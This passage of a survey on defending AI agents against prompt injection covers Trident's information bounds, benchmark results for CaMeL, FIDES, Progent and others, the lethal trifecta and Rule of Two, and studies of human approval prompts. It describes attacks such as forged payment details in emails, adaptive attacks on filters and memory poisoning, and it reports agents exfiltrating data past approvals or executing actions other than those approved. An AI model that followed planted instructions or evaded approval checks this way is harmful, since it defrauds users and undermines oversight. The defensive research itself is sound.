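In effect, ATrust lets a model endorse text because it is relevant, which is a weak reason to trust it. The forged letter, for example, is highly relevant to paying the rent. The filter is also a model that reads hostile text. When Zhang and Lu added a false assurance that the sources were reliable, the attack success rate against the GPT-4o mini agent rose from 3.6% to 12.1%.

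*Trident* measures and limits the influence of untrusted text. It divides the agent's work among three models. The planner never reads untrusted text, a second model reads it but can't use tools, and a third writes the policy from the user's request and other trusted inputs. The planner can send the second model questions that have a fixed set of answers. A question with k possible answers counts as log₂ k bits toward a limit that the administrator sets.

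In the caterer example, the planner receives two answers about the email: whether it contains an invoice, which counts as 1 bit, and which of three approved suppliers sent it, which counts as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The reading model also extracts the amount, but this is hidden from the planner. The policy permits one payment of up to $5,000, to the account in the supplier's own record. If an outsider has added new bank details to the email, a payment to that account fails because the account number came from the email, not the record. The email can still affect which supplier the agent pays and how much, within these limits.

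*Trident* proves a bound on this influence. Let β be the budget for answers and σ a second budget for signals such as whether a call failed. With the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices held fixed, an outsider can choose among at most

2^(β+σ)

different courses of action. If both budgets are zero, there is only one, and the untrusted text can't change the plan. This is slightly weaker than noninterference as defined above, since the bound doesn't count the contents of hidden values. The payment could still vary with the amount in the invoice.

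The bound quickly becomes loose. In the paper's benchmark, ReplanInject, the typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers, depending on the model. Even 19 bits allow more than 500,000 courses of action, many of which might be harmful if the policy permitted them. In their main tests, the researchers set the budgets too high for any run to reach. They credit the results to the policies, the user's review of unusual calls, and hiding the text.

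In most ReplanInject tasks, the content determines part of the plan, which is the situation *Trident* was built for. With GPT-4.1, *Trident* completed 54.2% of tasks under attack. At most 4.1% of attacks succeeded if the user approved every request, and none did if the user refused every request that showed the attacker's call. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 7.4% of tasks when there was no attack. In 574 of its 1,215 runs, CaMeL's policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker because the call depended on untrusted data. The policy would also block a call that depended on a genuine letter from the landlord.

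### The designs compared

*Trident* also includes a direct comparison on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1. The systems that can ask for approval, Progent and *Trident*, received it every time, which is the worst case for them:

| Design | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.5% | 56.9% | 34.1% |
| Progent | 76.3% | 64.0% | 4.6% |
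| CaMeL | 42.3% | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | 25.8% | 26.8% | 0.1% |
| *Trident* | 68.0% | 64.0% | 0.1% |

The figure for FIDES is about half what Costa and colleagues measured with GPT-4o, so the exact ranking depends on the model, the labels and the setup. The broader pattern is more reliable. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all nearly eliminated the benchmark's attacks, but they also kept the agent from completing many ordinary tasks. *Trident* disrupted fewer ordinary tasks, but each run cost about ten times as much as a run of the undefended agent.

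AgentDojo's standard attacks are also becoming too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, resisted all of them with no defense, but 12.9% of attacks on the undefended model succeeded in ReplanInject, where the injection is part of the content that the task requires. On AgentDojo, Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.6% of tasks without CaMeL and 46.4% with it, so the benchmark shows the loss of usefulness, but its standard attacks can't show any security benefit for this model.

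*AutoDojo* compares ten defenses under harder conditions by adapting its attacks to each one. This raised attack success rates most against filters. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the rate rose from 0% to 28.0% against the filter PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. DRIFT, which uses a model to judge changes to its plan, was harder to beat, but the rate against it still rose from 2.6% to 6.4%.

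CaMeL was the most effective defense overall, but it usually reduced task completion the most. Both CaMeL and ROPE, a 2026 system from several of the same researchers, track where data came from, so rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker as long as the policies are correct. ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if the value traces back to the user, and it reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points. These results suggest that tracking data doesn't have to reduce task completion as much as it does in CaMeL, though they should be treated with caution because the researchers have a stake in ROPE.

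How much the user specified also affected the results. Without a defense, the standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, 63.9% when a detail such as the payee was missing, and 87.5% when the user had left the action itself to a document. Adapted attacks on PIGuard succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything and 54.2% when the action was open. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in all three groups. On open-ended tasks, Progent and DRIFT often permitted only tools that read information, which prevents harmful actions but can leave the user's work undone.

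### What the guarantees cover

In CaMeL, an outsider's text can't directly rewrite the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. FIDES lets the plan change as the agent works, so it offers a different guarantee. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, which means the agent can't pass secrets directly to places where outsiders could read them. An outsider who sees which tools the agent calls might still infer something about those secrets. Costa and colleagues decided against full noninterference for secrets because it would in effect forbid the agent to do anything outsiders could see after it had read something secret.

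*Trident*'s guarantees don't depend on any of its models behaving well, and its researchers had the proofs checked by computer. But the proofs describe an idealized version of the system. To apply in practice, they require that:

- no outsider can write to a source marked as trusted;
- the tools report honestly where their data came from;
- every call passes through the monitor, and the monitor works correctly;
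- the administrator's policy has no gaps that an attacker could use.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that the labels and the software that copies them are therefore part of the trusted computing base. If an office marks its supplier records as trusted but lets suppliers edit their own bank details online, the system will accept a false account number as trusted.

Labels, like signatures, don't show whether information is true. A trusted record can be out of date, and *Trident*'s reading model may pass on a false answer if it has the right form. Even one bit can cause harm if it determines which of two permitted actions the agent takes, such as paying a disputed invoice or leaving it unpaid.

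Text shown to the user is even harder to control. Costa and colleagues note that an email could cause the isolated model to produce an empty summary without any forbidden tool call. SPA treats the user's screen as a destination with its own policy and can black out items that violate it, but a user who asks for a summary of a stranger's letter presumably wants to read the summary. If the summary gives a new bank account for the landlord, the user may send the rent there through a banking app, and no check on the assistant's tools will stop the payment.

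## Limits on combined abilities, and human approval

Integrity labels work only if the system records where each piece of data came from, and many agents don't do this. Without labels, the developer can still set a cruder limit by deciding in advance which abilities an agent may have at the same time, so that the agent can't cause the worst outcomes whatever it reads.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

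Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users not to give one agent all of these abilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for an attacker's text or images to reach the model;
- a way to communicate externally that could carry stolen data out.

Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. Willison wrote mainly for people who connect tools from different makers. A company can fix a leak in its own product, but it can't protect users from combinations they create themselves.

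Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on this idea but also covers harmful actions. It holds that an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously and needs at least supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection until models can reliably detect and refuse it.

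In Meta's example, an email assistant can avoid A by reading only mail from trusted senders, or avoid B by working where there is no sensitive data. It can avoid C by writing only to trusted recipients, or by sending a message only after a person has checked the draft. Avoiding C can therefore mean restricting it rather than removing it, and the protection then depends on how reliable the recipient list or the person's check is.

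### The rent assistant under both rules

As built, the rent assistant reads strangers' letters (A), can access the user's mailbox and bank account (B), and makes payments (C). The Rule of Two would therefore require supervision, which gives the user a chance to stop the payment to the impostor. The trifecta is less useful here because it concerns stolen data. Even if a payment couldn't reveal private information to the recipient, the assistant could still send the rent to the wrong account.

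A developer could split the assistant into a reader, which can access the mailbox but can't pay, and a payer, which can access the bank account but never reads mail. Each seems to have only two properties, but the payer also processes untrustworthy input if the reader can send it an account number, because the impostor's number can reach it that way.

The split works better if the reader may report only whether a rent reminder has arrived. The payer then takes the amount from the lease and the account from the user's list of payees. This prevents the payment to the impostor, but the assistant can no longer handle a genuine change of account without the user. It also can't respond to anything unusual in a letter, such as a refund or a disputed charge.

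An outsider can still influence that one answer. A forged reminder could make the payer pay the real landlord twice, unless the payer also checks whether this month's rent has already been paid. A forged letter saying that no rent is due could make the payment late. Both mistakes would be less costly than paying a thief, and easier to correct.

### Testing the rules

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers changes of state, but objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, clarified that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that the user's security doesn't depend on, as in a sandbox.

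This answers the objection but makes the rule stricter than it first appears, because almost any tool that can do something important for the user now counts as access to a sensitive system. An agent that reads untrusted text therefore can't take important actions without supervision, which is close to the privilege-drop rule that David C relays.

Memory also weakens the rule. An agent could read web pages in one session and make payments in the next, with only two properties each time. If it saved a note in between, an outsider's text could influence both sessions. *MemHarmBench* (2026) tests this case. The attack text is present only in the first session, and the agent starts the second with an ordinary task and its saved memory. The benchmark separately measures whether the agent kept the planted instruction and whether it later followed it. Gadgil and colleagues found that even a model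 that refuses a planted instruction may leave it in memory for a later session. The agent therefore has to treat such memories as untrustworthy input in the new session, which gives it property A again.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to sensitive systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate externally before it gains access to those systems. The change has to be permanent because the web pages are still in the context.

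Many useful agents need all three properties. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It also warns that the rule doesn't address agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in their answers. A design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without thinking.

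Willison considers external communication the easiest of the trifecta's abilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Willison approved of it in June 2026 because it appears to rely on fixed rules that attackers can't bypass by manipulating the model. Planted text can still make an answer wrong. The mode also disables some useful functions, so OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk.

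Better models could eventually make such restrictions unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test the check with 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even without the check, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%.

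These results depend heavily on the attacks. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimized against an older model, whereas the stronger attacker in Anthropic's September coding tests usually succeeded when Opus 5 had no safeguards. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the auto mode results and still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That caution seems justified while results can vary so much with the attacker.

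### How much harm an agent can complete

The Rule of Two treats an agent that can spend $10 the same as one that can spend $10,000. OpenAI's guide for companies offers three measures that distinguish them:

- The **reachable surface** covers what the agent could read or use, what it could do, and where it could send information.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that is still possible once the security controls are working.
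- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

In the guide's example of an agent that fixes a bug, the company's code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and disable a security test. The agent can read the code and run tests, but it can only propose a fix as a draft for others to review.

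The agent's reach includes the repository, the tests and any network destination it can contact. The repository's rules block both unsafe changes, and limits on network traffic help keep the code from leaking. The agent could still waste time or propose a harmful change that a reviewer might miss. If the controls hold, the agent can only draft changes to the code, because it can't merge them itself.

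The rent assistant's maximum completed effect depends on the total it can spend before anyone reviews its payments, so it needs a monthly spending limit as well as a limit on each payment.

The guide gives no formula for comparing different kinds of harm, so the measures are mainly useful for finding where an agent needs another limit. They also show the limits of human approval. In a second example, an agent reads customer records and drafts a reply for a person to approve. The approval controls whether the agent sends the reply, but it can't undo the agent's access to the records or prevent a leak through another permitted route.

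### What an approver sees

A person often makes the independent decision that limits an agent, by clicking "approve". Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that gave them little insight or control.

Prompts also tend to show commands without explaining what they do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts to avoid answering hundreds of them. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script may look routine, but approving it allows everything in the script.

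*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, then ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the final request reveals the problem.

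The researchers recruited 80 volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four types of prompt. Each person judged six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
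| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more of the facts. Also stating the consequence may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, stating it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the display stated the consequence.

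Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Real users may do worse, since they would have less reason to expect trouble than people in the study, where half of the requests were unsafe.

### Whether the approval covers the call and its cause

An approval protects the user only if the system executes the call the user approved. If the user approves $1,200 to the account ending in 4417, the harness should not accept that approval for another amount or account. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that an agent can execute a different action from the one the user approved. Their design ties each approval to the exact arguments and checks again if they change. The harness should also accept each approval only once, or one click could authorize the same payment twice.

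Many approvals are deliberately broader, so the user approves later calls without seeing them. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, notes that some coding agents let users grant permission for a whole session or longer. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts.

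An approval prompt can show the exact call without showing why the agent proposed it. If the prompt reads "Pay $1,200 to this account?", the user can't see that the account number came from a letter that arrived yesterday, and may assume that the agent took it from the payee list.

People are poor at noticing such influence by themselves. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 participants realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one of the nine scenarios, a hidden note in a job application biased the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. This suggests that a user who sees only the agent's account of events will rarely discover an outsider's role, although the study measured whether people noticed deception during their work, not how often approval prompts fail.

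The researchers found that warnings work best when they interrupt the user and are easy to check. For the rent payment, the prompt could show the old and new account numbers, the email that supplied the new one, and the landlord's phone number from the lease. The user would still have to call the landlord to confirm the change. The system would also need a reliable record of where the new account number came from, since the agent's own explanation might repeat the impostor's claim.

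### How often people catch a bad request

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. This difference doesn't prove that users approve commands carelessly, because most commands are presumably safe and users may reject a harmless plan for being unhelpful.

Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

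The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible explanation, though people who reached 50 prompts may also have worked differently from the others. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it was making auto mode the default. Still, these factors would have to explain a very large gap between the testers and auto mode. Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

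Two other studies suggest that people become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for agent-written code rose over time, by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's code and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of code from Devin, another coding agent. Better code could explain some of the rise, but the study's analysis of reviewers' comments favored habituation. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

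People did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. Another reviewed only the actions that a model flagged. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

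| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Approval rate when asked about an unrequested action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Approve what a model flags | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The blocking rate is much higher than in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of familiar actions and answered at most 18 prompts. Some approvals may also have been reasonable. For example, nearly everyone allowed the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight, which counted as an unrequested action.

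The rules performed worst largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed the decision until the agent acted. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules. Fewer prompts therefore didn't make people more careful in this study, though a session of 18 actions is too short to test whether fatigue might build up over hundreds.

### Asking only about rare, irreversible actions

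The main argument for asking for approval less often is that when people see a prompt, they should have a realistic reason to expect trouble. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 calls, one of which is dangerous. If the system asks about every call, one prompt in 1,000 should be refused. If it can safely skip 95% of the harmless calls and still ask about the dangerous one, about one in 51 should be. The user also has more time to examine each request.

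Human approval works only if the system knows which calls to ask about. Yan built a classifier that sorted tools by their consequences, and in a simulation it failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. Reversibility can also be hard to judge, because reading a confidential file changes nothing on the computer but may lead to a disclosure that nobody can undo. A series of harmless-looking steps can also set up a harmful one, as the auditor example shows.

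Asking a person about a flagged call also means that the person may approve it. In Yan's study, the model flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people approved 46.1% of them. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the user's task required. Hossain and colleagues' automated monitor also reduced one agent's unsafe actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, without asking anyone. In another 120 runs, completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100.

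Approval is therefore most useful when the action is sometimes right and the person can find out something the software can't. A payment to a new account meets both conditions, because the landlord may really have changed banks and the user can call to check. Publishing a company's secret keys meets neither, so the system should refuse to do it. If the user can easily undo an action, it may be enough to let the agent proceed and show what it did. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether an action is recoverable, which would help users decide which requests to examine most closely.

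For the rent assistant, this means it can make the usual monthly payment to the known account without a prompt, within a fixed total. A new account would trigger a prompt that shows where the account number came from and asks the user to confirm it with the landlord. Since landlords rarely change accounts, the user might see this prompt once in several years.
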